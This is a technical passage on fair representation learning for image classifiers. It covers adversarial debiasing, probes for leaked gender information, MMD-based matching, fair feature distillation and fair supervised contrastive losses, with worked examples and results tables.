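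Averaging within groups also handles imbalance. If 90% of the images show men, an adversary that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate, but its $V$ is zero. Madras and colleagues show that cross-entropy can misdirect the adversary on unbalanced data. They also show that if the best adversary receives only the classifier's decisions, $V$ equals the gap, and training amounts to adding a penalty on the gap to the loss.

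The choice of objective matters in practice. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports these gaps for LAFTR, in percentage points, with the equalized odds gap as a sum:

| LAFTR trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2.9 | 24.4 | 2.7 |
| Equalized odds | 12.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 9.8 | 15.4 | 2.2 |

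Each version has the smallest gap on the measure it was trained for, and the equalized odds gap is more than three times as large for the version trained for parity as for the version trained for equalized odds.

### How the training goes wrong

All these arguments assume the best possible adversary, but a real one may be too simple. Suppose $z$ has two coordinates, with group 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and group 1 at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The product of the coordinates is $1$ for group 0 and $-1$ for group 1, so it identifies the group exactly. But a linear adversary trained with cross-entropy learns to predict a probability of 50% for all four points, because both groups have the same mean. The encoder then gets no signal that $z$ still contains information about the group.

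Even a powerful enough adversary can lag behind the encoder, because the encoder changes at every step and the adversary has learned only from earlier versions of $z$. It may then score near chance even though $z$ still encodes the sensitive attribute in a different way. Training the adversary for longer between encoder updates, as Alvi and colleagues do, reduces this risk but takes more computation.

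Training can also oscillate. Let $e$ be the difference between the groups' average vectors along one direction, and $a$ the adversary's weight on that direction. To first order, the adversary gains when $ae$ is large and the encoder gains when it is small:

$$e \leftarrow e - \tau a, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \tau e$$

The solution is $e = a = 0$, but each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. The encoder keeps moving the groups past each other, and the adversary's predictions keep changing in response. Other forces in real networks can damp this, but Zhang and colleagues write that training diverged quickly with the wrong settings. Their models also tended to end closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they let $\gamma$ grow with the square root of the number of steps and shrank the step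 size. Their convergence argument assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge doesn't hold for most neural networks.

Even when adversarial training works as intended, it can remove class information along with the attribute. Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations, which come from how the data was collected, from inherent dependence between class and attribute. Removing inherent dependence always reduces accuracy, but removing a spurious correlation does not necessarily do so. For overall invariance, a lower bound on the error quantifies this reduction.

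Faces seem to involve some of both. When Alvi and colleagues trained a network to estimate age while removing gender, the distributions of predicted ages for men and women became more alike. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.4% for women and from 79.4% to 78.9% for men, which widened the gap between them from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Removing ancestral origin and head pose as well lowered overall accuracy from 79% to 74%. When the network predicted gender instead, removing the other three attributes left accuracy at 99%. Kim and colleagues also found smaller gains on faces than in their other tests, and suggest that age and gender share visual features.

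### Testing with a probe

Chance-level accuracy from the adversary shows only that one network, at one point in training, could not predict the attribute. A better test is to freeze the encoder, train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict $s$ from $z$, and measure its accuracy on new images. Because the encoder no longer changes, the probe can train until its accuracy stops improving, and it can also be larger than the adversary. To test invariance within each class, the probe is trained and scored on one class at a time.

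In a hypothetical example, a test set has 500 images from each of two groups. The training adversary identifies the group correctly for 260 images in each (52%), which is within sampling error of guessing. A new probe with two hidden layers is correct for 400 images in each (80%).

LAFTR's score for a classifier that predicts the group correctly at rate $a$ in both groups is $V = 2a - 1$. The training adversary's score suggests that no classifier built on $z$ could have a parity gap much above 4 points. But the probe, which is also a classifier built on $z$, assigns 80% of one group and 20% of the other to group 1, a gap of 60 points, so the encoder has learned little beyond how to defeat its own adversary.

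The network's actual class head may not use the information, so its gap isn't necessarily 60 points, and researchers should measure it directly. A probe matters most when others will train new classifiers on the same encoder. A low probe score doesn't prove invariance, since a stronger probe might score higher.

Madras and colleagues tested whether a separate network could predict age group from LAFTR's representation of medical insurance records. The network was 76.1% accurate with LAFTR's representation and 78.7% accurate with an unprotected one, while always guessing the larger group gave about 74%. Measured by accuracy above that baseline, LAFTR removed a little over half of the usable information about age.

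*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the probe into a pass-or-fail test. The method trains an encoder and then a separate adversary on one part of the data, and uses the rest to compute a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap. If the interval extends beyond the user's limit, the method returns no encoder. Using separate data keeps overfitting from making the gap look too small.

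Such a test needs a lot of data. In the invented example, the adversary with a 4-point gap has a 95% interval from about −2 to 10 points, so 1,000 images are too few to certify a limit of 5 points. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues can only approximate. A test based on the weaker network in the example would badly understate the risk.

### Leakage from balanced data

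Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, used probes to test whether balancing a dataset keeps gender out of a model's predictions. They worked with two photograph datasets, COCO and imSitu, and kept only the images with people. The task in COCO is to name the objects in a scene, and the task in imSitu is to name the activity.

Leakage here is the accuracy with which a separately trained network, the attacker, predicts gender. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it is given only the true labels, such as "plate" and "fork", and model leakage is its accuracy when it is given only the model's outputs. The attacker is trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%.

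A model that makes mistakes should leak less about gender than the true labels do, because random errors weaken the link between labels and gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until their F1 score matches that of the model's predictions, then measure dataset leakage again. They define bias amplification as model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are predicted.

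They then balanced the training data by discarding images until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women. All figures except the number of images are percentages or percentage points:

| Training data | Training images | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
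| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing nearly eliminated leakage from the labels, but the models' outputs still revealed gender, and amplification didn't fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may use them as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the model will predict cooking more often for women, even when the cooking label is balanced.

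The amplification figures probably overstate the problem, because the attacker on the dataset is given yes-or-no labels while the attacker on the model is given the raw scores behind each prediction. Raw scores contain more detail, some of which may reveal gender without affecting any decision.

Wang and colleagues next attached an adversary to the network's last convolutional layer. They trained the adversary to recognise gender before letting it influence the encoder, and gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch. Each entry below gives model leakage, then F1 score, in per cent.

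| Method | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5 / 53.8 | 76.9 / 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5 / 51.8 | 75.7 / 37.3 |
| Box around each person blacked out | 64.0 / 41.8 | 63.1 / 22.8 |
| Adversary | 64.9 / 52.5 | 62.7 / 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9 / 39.0 | 57.5 / 30.4 |

Adversarial training reduced leakage about as much as blacking out every person did, but it lowered F1 far less. The attacker could still identify gender from the surroundings 63% to 64% of the time when the people were hidden, so the adversary had to remove much more than faces.

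Model leakage fell by 5.5 percentage points on COCO and 14.3 on imSitu, and remained well above 50%. Wang and colleagues write in one place that they cut it by over 53% and 67%, but those figures are the reductions in amplification. The attacker was given only the final outputs. Those are computed from the layer that the adversary was supposed to clean, so the best possible probe of that layer would recover at least as much. Leakage doesn't measure whether the change made recognition more equal for men and women.

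### Results from 2025

Adversaries that learn too quickly or too slowly are still a problem in recent work. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) describes this as a common failing and proposes a confusion loss that focuses on the categories that are hardest for the adversary to distinguish. The method also splits the encoder's output into one part for the target and another for the sensitive information, and discards the second part after training.

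With the new method, an adversary could identify an object's exact class in CIFAR-100 16% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Plain adversarial training had left that figure at 80%, but two earlier methods had already reached 16% and another 14%. The new method was more accurate on the target task, at 82% against 71% to 80%. On CelebA, where the secret was the person's identity, the adversary's accuracy was below 1%, compared with less than 0.1% by chance. These results show that adversarial training can hide much of the secret information in images, but object class and identity are not the group attributes that fairness research mostly studies.

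Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, address race and age in face images. They describe a training objective with gradient reversal and a penalty on the true positive gap, but the experiments they report used ordinary cross-entropy and changed only the dataset. These experiments did not test the adversary, so the smaller gaps they found are evidence only for better data.

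An adversary's score is easy to misread. In Klein and Nabi's results on census records, the adversary recovered the sensitive attribute 62% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for the other methods they tested. The usual sensitive attribute for this dataset is gender, and 67% of the people in Zhang and colleagues' test set are men. If Klein and Nabi used the same attribute and their data has a similar share of men, always answering "man" would beat the adversary by 5 percentage points, which suggests that the adversary was badly trained.

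## Matching representations across groups, and what invariance costs

An encoder can also learn invariance without an adversary. The alternative is to measure with a fixed formula how far apart the groups' vectors lie, and to add that distance to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + c\,D^2(p_0, p_1)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the vector $z$ in the two groups, and $c$ is a fixed weight. Training doesn't use a second network, which could lag behind or oscillate. For invariance within each class, the penalty is the sum of the distances between the groups in each class.

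### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference in average value that any function from a fixed family $\mathcal{F}$ can find between two distributions:

$$D(p_0, p_1) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_1}[f(z)]\big)$$

The function $f$ does the job of an adversary, but for a suitable family the best $f$ has a closed form and needs no training. The family comes from a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(z, z') = \exp\!\big(-\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $n_0$ vectors $z_i$ from group 0 and $n_1$ vectors $z'_j$ from group 1, the estimate is

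$$\hat D^2 = \frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z'_i, z'_j) - \frac{2}{n_0 n_1}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z'_j)$$

This is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average within group 1, minus twice the average between them.

Take one-dimensional vectors and $\sigma = 1$. Group 0 has points at 0 and 2, and group 1 has points at 1 and 3. Within group 0, each point has similarity 1 to itself and $e^{-2} = 0.135$ to the other, for an average of 0.568. Group 1 has the same average. Between the groups, three of the four pairs are one unit apart, with similarity 0.607, and the pair 0 and 3 has similarity 0.011, for an average of 0.458. The squared MMD is $0.568 + 0.568 - 2 \times 0.458 = 0.220$. The table adds two other positions for group 1:

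| Group 1's points | Within group 0 | Within group 1 | Between groups | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.458 | 0.220 |
| 0.2 and 2.2 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.562 | 0.012 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.568 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.355 |

In the last row both groups have a mean of 1, so a penalty on the difference in means would be zero, but the MMD is above zero because the groups differ in spread. The MMD also detects the difference between groups in the four-point example, where a linear adversary did no better than chance. The squared distance there is 0.75.

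The result depends heavily on $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 10$, all the points look alike and the value in the last row drops below 0.0001. If $\sigma$ is very small, points in different groups have almost no similarity unless they are very close together, so the gradient vanishes.

This estimate is also unreliable in small batches. Its sums compare each vector with itself, which makes it too high on average. If the two distributions are identical and different vectors have an average similarity of 0.6, eight images from each group give an expected value of $(1/8 + 1/8)(1 - 0.6) = 0.10$ instead of zero. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this excess, but the estimate still varies from batch to batch.

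A probe can succeed even when the MMD is small. In the middle row of the table, the squared distance is only 0.012, but no point belongs to both groups, so a flexible enough probe could tell them apart every time. The best possible probe's accuracy is determined by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) gives this accuracy as $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d_{\text{TV}})$ for groups of equal size. Total variation is very hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, so researchers train probes instead.

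### Bounds on mutual information

Penalising the mutual information $I(z; s)$ directly is another option. An adversary gives only a lower bound on it, so the true value may stay high. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived an upper bound:

$$I(z; s) \;\le\; I(z; x) \;-\; H(x \mid s) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z, s)\big]$$

The first term is how much information $z$ keeps about the image. The last is the error of a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the image from $z$ and $s$ together. Because the decoder already receives $s$, also storing $s$ in $z$ raises the first term without reducing the last, so training removes it from $z$. The middle term doesn't depend on the encoder, so it doesn't affect training. But its value is unknown for photographs, so we can't use the bound to certify how much information about $s$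 is left in $z$.

Moyer and colleagues trained new probes to recover gender from the finished representations of US census records. The probes were right 77.6% of the time with the new method, 88.8% with an adversarial method and 88.2% with an earlier method that uses an MMD penalty. Always guessing the larger group was right 67.5% of the time. The new method predicted the target as accurately as the MMD method and slightly better than the adversarial one. The encoders had a single layer, and the data were tabular. Reconstructing a photograph is much harder for the decoder, and the approach has spread less in image recognition. *FairEnc* (2026), a system for detecting glaucoma from retinal images, uses a mutual-information penalty alongside an adversary.

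### Fair feature distillation

Matching the groups to each other says nothing about where they should meet, and a network can satisfy the penalty by discarding useful features. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, tried to prevent this with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Their method, MFD, first trains a teacher in the ordinary way, without regard to fairness. A student with the same architecture then learns the task while its features in each group are pulled towards the teacher's features for that class, averaged over groups:

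$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_{y}\sum_{s} D^2\big(p^{T}_{y},\; p^{S}_{s,y}\big)$$

Here $p^T_y$ is the distribution of the teacher's features for class $y$ with all groups pooled equally, and $p^S_{s,y}$ is the distribution of the student's features in cell $(s,y)$. Both sets of features come from the last layer before the classifier. Each batch has equal numbers from every cell, so that no cell's distribution is estimated from only one or two images.

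This one penalty does two jobs. Squared MMD is a squared distance between averages in the space that the kernel defines, so for two groups the inner sum splits exactly:

$$\sum_s D^2\big(p^T_y, p^S_{s,y}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D^2\big(p^S_{0,y}, p^S_{1,y}\big) + 2\,D^2\big(p^T_y, \bar p^S_y\big)$$

where $\bar p^S_y$ is the equal mixture of the student's two groups. The left term on the right-hand side pushes the groups together, and the other keeps their mixture close to the teacher. Suppose that, along one direction, the student's groups average 0.2 and 0.8 and the teacher averages 0.4. The penalty is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$, of which $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)^2 = 0.18$ is for the gap between the groups and $2(0.1)^2 = 0.02$ for the distance from the teacher. If the penalty reaches zero, the student's features are invariant within each class, which guarantees equalized odds.

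Jung and colleagues' method removes information about the group by making the student match both groups to the same distribution, which is the average of the teacher's distributions for the two groups. If the teacher puts one group at −1 and the other at +1, the average has half its mass at each point, and the student must spread both groups over those two points. Jung and colleagues explain that averaging over groups washes out the teacher's group-specific features. That isn't quite right, because the method averages distributions rather than vectors, so the two values don't cancel.

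They tested three tasks. One used a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes were mostly in colour and five mostly in greyscale, with colour as the attribute. The others were age in three bands across four racial groups in UTKFace, and "attractive" with gender in CelebA. Each entry gives accuracy, then the largest difference between groups in the rate of correct answers, averaged over classes, in per cent:

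| Training, 2021 | Skewed CIFAR-10 | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.6 / 15.6 | 74.5 / 21.9 | 78.3 / 21.0 |
| Equal draws from every cell | 82.7 / 3.3 | 75.2 / 24.3 | 79.7 / 4.9 |
| Matching without a teacher | 82.5 / 3.0 | 72.4 / 19.5 | 79.8 / 2.6 |
| MFD | 82.8 / 2.7 | 74.7 / 17.8 | 80.2 / 5.5 |

The evidence that a teacher protects accuracy comes mostly from UTKFace, where adding one raised accuracy by 2.3 points over matching alone and also reduced the gap between groups. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA the teacher added 0.3 points, and on CelebA the gap was twice as large with the teacher as without. Sampling equally from every cell accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but it failed on UTKFace, where matching features helped.

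Jung and colleagues also trained the student with teachers that varied in unfairness, and the student was always more accurate than a network trained from scratch. But only the student used balanced batches, which by themselves raise accuracy on that dataset by about 3 points.

### Separate pathways in a vision transformer

Current image systems often start from a large pretrained network that developers leave unchanged. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to one such network, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The method freezes the transformer and inserts two sets of adapters, small trainable blocks in each layer. One set produces a task vector, and the other produces a sensitive vector, which is trained to predict $s$.

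1. The program shortens the sensitive vector, if necessary, to a maximum length $C$.
2. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $C\sigma$ to every coordinate.
3. It joins the noisy vector to the task vector, and a classifier predicts $y$ from the two together.

Training adds three penalties to the task loss. The first is a loss for predicting $s$ from the sensitive vector. The second, an orthogonality loss, keeps the two vectors at right angles and uses a kernel measure called HSIC to reduce the dependence between the task vector and $s$. With two groups, HSIC is the squared MMD between them times a factor that depends on how many images each group has in the batch. The third, a fairness loss, penalises the difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities, as in the gap regularisation of Chuang and Mroueh. The model still adds noise after training, so the same photograph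 can get slightly different scores each time.

Tang and colleagues switched the parts on and off for the task of recognising smiles in CelebA, with gender as the attribute. The figures are percentages or percentage points from single runs:

| Parts in use | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Probe's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three below | 93.1 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 98.9 |
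| Noise and orthogonality loss | 93.2 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 52.9 |
| Fairness loss | 92.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 98.9 |
| Noise, orthogonality and fairness losses | 93.1 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 52.1 |

Adding noise prevented the probe from detecting gender but didn't change the parity gap. The fairness loss cut that gap by more than a third, although gender remained fully readable. In this experiment, hiding the attribute therefore did little to equalise the predictions, and equalising them did little to hide it. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing leakage makes predictions fairer, but the only support for that here is the lower equalized odds gap when all the parts are combined.

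The probe's 52.1% accuracy also understates how much gender information can be recovered. A probe given only the task vector identified gender 68.3% of the time. The joined vector contains the task vector unchanged, so a good probe could ignore the noisy half and score at least 68.3%. But the noise obscured that signal, and probes with up to ten hidden layers did no better than 52.4%. When the researchers averaged 50 noisy copies of the sensitive vector, the probe's accuracy rose to 92.5%. Anyone who can query the encoder repeatedly with the same photograph could do this averaging.

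Another test varied the batch size, with "big nose" as the target and age as the attribute. About 77% of the images belong to the larger age group. Cutting the batch from 256 images to 128 lowered the equal opportunity gap from 17.3 to 3.8 points and the parity gap from 22.9 to 12.3. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.0%, and to 81.5% with batches of 64. Tang and colleagues warn that the gaps probably shrank because the predictions got worse, since a classifier closer to guessing treats groups more alike.

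The warning is sound in general but can't be the whole explanation here. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.7% and 71.3%, well above the 50% that guessing would give. Small batches also make the estimated gap noisier, which strengthens the penalty on its absolute value. Chance may also play a part, because another table lists a parity gap of 15.8 for a model trained with the best settings on the same task.

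### The price of exact overall invariance

Suppose an encoder did achieve exact overall invariance. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that it would have to pay for it whenever the positive class is more common in one group. Let $b_s = P(y = 1 \mid s)$ be the base rate in group $s$, and $\text{Err}_s$ the error rate there. Any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, and so any classifier built on an invariant representation, has

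$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |b_0 - b_1|$$

The proof takes three steps. Write $r_s = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s)$ for the rate of positive predictions.

1. A classifier whose rate of positive predictions differs from the base rate must make at least that many errors: $|b_s - r_s| = |\mathbb{E}[y - \hat y \mid s]| \le \mathbb{E}[\,|y - \hat y|\, \mid s] = \text{Err}_s$.
2. Demographic parity makes the two prediction rates equal, so $r_0 = r_1 = r$.
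3. By the triangle inequality, going from $b_0$ to $b_1$ by way of $r$ can't be shorter than going directly: $|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - r| + |r - b_1| \le \text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1$.

With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the error rates must add up to at least 0.4, and at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. This holds even if every image shows its class perfectly. The developer can only choose who bears the errors:

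| Positive predictions in each group | Lowest error, group 0 | Lowest error, group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If group 0 makes up 90% of the data, the overall error in the first row is only 4%, all of it in group 1. Training that minimises average loss under an invariance constraint will therefore tend to concentrate the resulting error in the smaller group.

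For blond hair in CelebA, with base rates of 24% and 2% for the two genders, the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 22 percentage points. At least one gender then has an error rate of 11% or more, while a model trained in the ordinary way misclassifies about 5% of images overall.

Approximate invariance allows a lower sum of error rates across the two groups, because the lower bound falls to $|b_0 - b_1| - \Delta_{\text{DP}}$. Zhao and Gordon tested this on census records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000. As they increased the weight on an adversary, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2 and the sum of the error rates rose from 27.5 points to 29.5. A weight ten times larger reduced the gap only to 2.8 but raised the sum to 36.0. The bound at that point is 16.9, so most of the last increase came from poor training rather than from a mathematical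 limit. The gap in error rates between men and women hardly changed throughout, starting at 11.5 points and ending at 11.2.

### What within-class invariance gives up

Invariance within each class avoids this bound because it doesn't force the prediction rates to be equal. Both groups have the same true and false positive rates, and the rates of positive predictions differ by

$$r_0 - r_1 = (b_0 - b_1)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

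A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Its parity gap equals the difference in base rates, 0.4 in the example, so it violates demographic parity, but the lower bound on its errors drops to $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. The parity gap grows as the classifier separates the classes better. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that the gap never exceeds the difference in base rates.

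They also derived the accuracy gap that remains, $|b_0 - b_1| \cdot |\text{FPR} - \text{FNR}|$, where FNR is the share of positives missed. The gap is zero when the two error rates are equal, so their method, CFair, gives both classes equal weight in the loss. On census records, CFair nearly eliminated an accuracy gap of about 12 points. Total error rose, however, because three quarters of the people in the data are in the negative class, and equal weighting leads to more errors on them.

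Invariance can increase error even when the lower bound is zero. The bound is also zero for overall invariance when base rates are equal, since a perfect classifier then satisfies parity. But it doesn't account for images that don't allow a perfect classifier. Suppose 30% of each group is positive, and the class can be determined perfectly from the images in group 0, but the images in group 1 contain no information about it. The lowest achievable errors are as follows.

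| Requirement | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Overall invariance | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| Invariance within each class | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Without an invariance requirement, the best policy in group 1 is to classify everyone as negative. Overall invariance forces the classifier to flag the same share of people there as in group 0, 30%. It has to choose them at random, so it misclassifies $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of group 1. Within-class invariance is worse still, because the vectors in group 1 can't depend on the class, so those in group 0 can't either. The classifier can then no longer distinguish positives from negatives in group 0, and no one in group 1 benefits.

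Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a broader argument about overall invariance that doesn't depend on base rates. They divide an image's features into those caused by the class and those caused by the attribute. If the attribute's features don't help predict $y$, ideal ordinary training already ignores them. If they do help, removing them lowers performance on any test data that resembles the training data. Invariance can therefore help only when the test data differ from the training data.

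The argument has two weak points. It applies to training with unlimited data, whereas a real network may rely on irrelevant features and benefit from losing them. Its claim that an invariant representation can use only the features caused by the class also isn't always true. Suppose half the lesions in each group are malignant, and that malignant lesions look dark on one skin type and light on the other. An encoder could infer the skin type, apply the right rule and output only the diagnosis, which would carry no information about skin type because malignancy is equally common in both groups.

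Still, the argument fits the evidence for MFD. Jung and colleagues balanced their test sets across groups and classes, so their test images lacked the link between gender and "attractive" that the network could exploit in CelebA's training images. Ignoring that link raised accuracy on the balanced test, but could have lowered it on test images with the original proportions.

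## Contrastive losses that ignore the sensitive attribute

A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give similar vectors to images that belong together and dissimilar vectors to images that don't. It compares individual images, whereas matching methods compare whole groups of vectors. What the encoder learns depends on which images it has to tell apart, so a developer can discourage it from using a sensitive attribute by changing the comparisons. This requires neither an adversary nor an estimate of the distance between two distributions.

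### Anchors, positives and negatives

The training program makes two randomly cropped and altered views of each image in a batch, so a batch of 128 images gives 256 views. The encoder, followed by a small network called the projection head, turns each view into a vector $z$ of length 1. The similarity of two views is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors are identical and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

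Each view takes a turn as the anchor. Its positives are the views that should end up close to it, and its negatives are the views that should end up far away. In the original form of contrastive learning, which uses no class labels, the only positive is the other view of the same image. Supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats every other view of the anchor's class as a positive and every view of another class as a negative. Its loss is

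$$L_{\text{SupCon}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of positives of anchor $i$, and $A(i)$ is the set of all views except the anchor. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive $p$ in a draw weighted towards similar views. The temperature $\tau$ (no longer a step size) controls how strong this weighting is. A view with similarity 0.6 is 2.2 times as likely to be picked as one with similarity 0.2 when $\tau = 0.5$, and 55 times as likely when $\tau = 0.1$.

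After this stage, the developer discards the projection head, freezes the encoder and trains an ordinary classifier on its output.

### Why SupCon learns the attribute

SupCon often produces more accurate models than cross-entropy, but Park and colleagues found two faults with it on biased data. One is that the encoder can lower the loss by encoding the sensitive attribute.

Take an anchor with four positives, three of which share its attribute, and four negatives, one of which shares it. At first the encoder ignores the attribute. Then it starts to encode it, which adds 0.2 to the anchor's similarity with views that share the attribute and subtracts 0.2 from the rest:

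| Views compared with the anchor | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Three positives, same attribute | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One positive, other attribute | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One negative, same attribute | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Three negatives, other attribute | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With $\tau = 0.5$, the anchor's loss before the change is

$$\log\big(4e^{1.2} + 4e^{0.4}\big) - 1.2 = 2.957 - 1.2 = 1.757$$

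and afterwards it is

$$\log\big(3e^{1.6} + 2e^{0.8} + 3e^{0}\big) - 1.4 = 3.105 - 1.4 = 1.705$$

The change lowers the loss, so gradient descent favours it. But the positive from the other group is now no closer to the anchor than the negative from the anchor's own group.

Park and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised dataset with $m$ equally sized classes and $m$ equally sized attribute groups. Each class is paired with a different attribute group and has $r$ times as many images from that group as from any other. The bias is strong, with $r > m^2$. Under these conditions, and with several approximations, more information about the attribute always means a lower SupCon loss.

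With two classes, $r$ must exceed 4. CelebA's "attractive" label doesn't meet this condition, because the training set has 3.4 women per man among the faces labelled attractive and 1.6 men per woman among the others. But the condition seems stricter than necessary for two classes. In a class with $r$ images of one group per image of the other, the number of pairs that share the attribute is proportional to $r^2 + 1$, and the number that don't is proportional to $2r$. The difference, $(r-1)^2$, is positive for any $r$ above 1, so encoding the attribute brings the positives closer together on average even when the bias is mild.

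This reasoning covers only small changes to the similarities. The worked example uses an anchor from a large cell. For an anchor from a small cell, most positives belong to the other group, so the same encoding raises the loss. With the example's similarities and a large batch from the idealised dataset, a shift of 0.2 lowers the average loss only if $r$ is above about 3.4. SupCon therefore favours some encoding of the attribute on most real datasets, and more of it when the bias is stronger.

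Large cells also dominate the loss. SupCon divides by each anchor's number of positives but doesn't correct for how many anchors come from each cell, or for how the positives are split between groups. Among the CelebA faces labelled attractive, pairs of women carry about 60% of the loss's weight and pairs of men only 5%. The encoder learns to place attractive women close together and far from other faces, but does this less well for attractive men.

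### Changing the negatives

Encoding the attribute lowers the loss partly because it pushes away negatives from the other group, which the encoder can tell from the anchor by their attribute alone. The fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL) of Park and colleagues leaves those comparisons out:

| | Same attribute as the anchor | Other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as the anchor | pulled closer | pulled closer |
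| Other class | pushed away | left out |

If $N_s(i)$ is the set of views with another class but the anchor's own attribute value, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FSCL}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in N_s(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

In the worked example, only one negative remains. The loss starts at $0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$ and rises to $0.8 - 1.4 = -0.6$ when the encoder adds the attribute, so gradient descent now discourages this encoding. The loss can be negative because the positives no longer appear in the denominator.

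The size of this penalty depends on the mix of positives. Suppose encoding the attribute adds $\delta$ to the similarities of views that share it and subtracts $\delta$ from the others, and let $q$ be the fraction of positives that share the anchor's attribute. The average positive term changes by $(2q-1)\delta/\tau$ and the logarithm of the denominator by $\delta/\tau$, so the loss changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} - (2q-1)\frac{\delta}{\tau} = 2(1-q)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

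This is never negative, but it shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 1. FSCL therefore discourages the encoding least for anchors in the largest cells, which make up most of the data.

FSCL+ corrects this while also addressing the dominance of large cells. It averages over the anchors within each cell $c$, and over the positives within each attribute value $k$:

$$L_{\text{FSCL+}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\; \sum_{k} \frac{1}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in N_s(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

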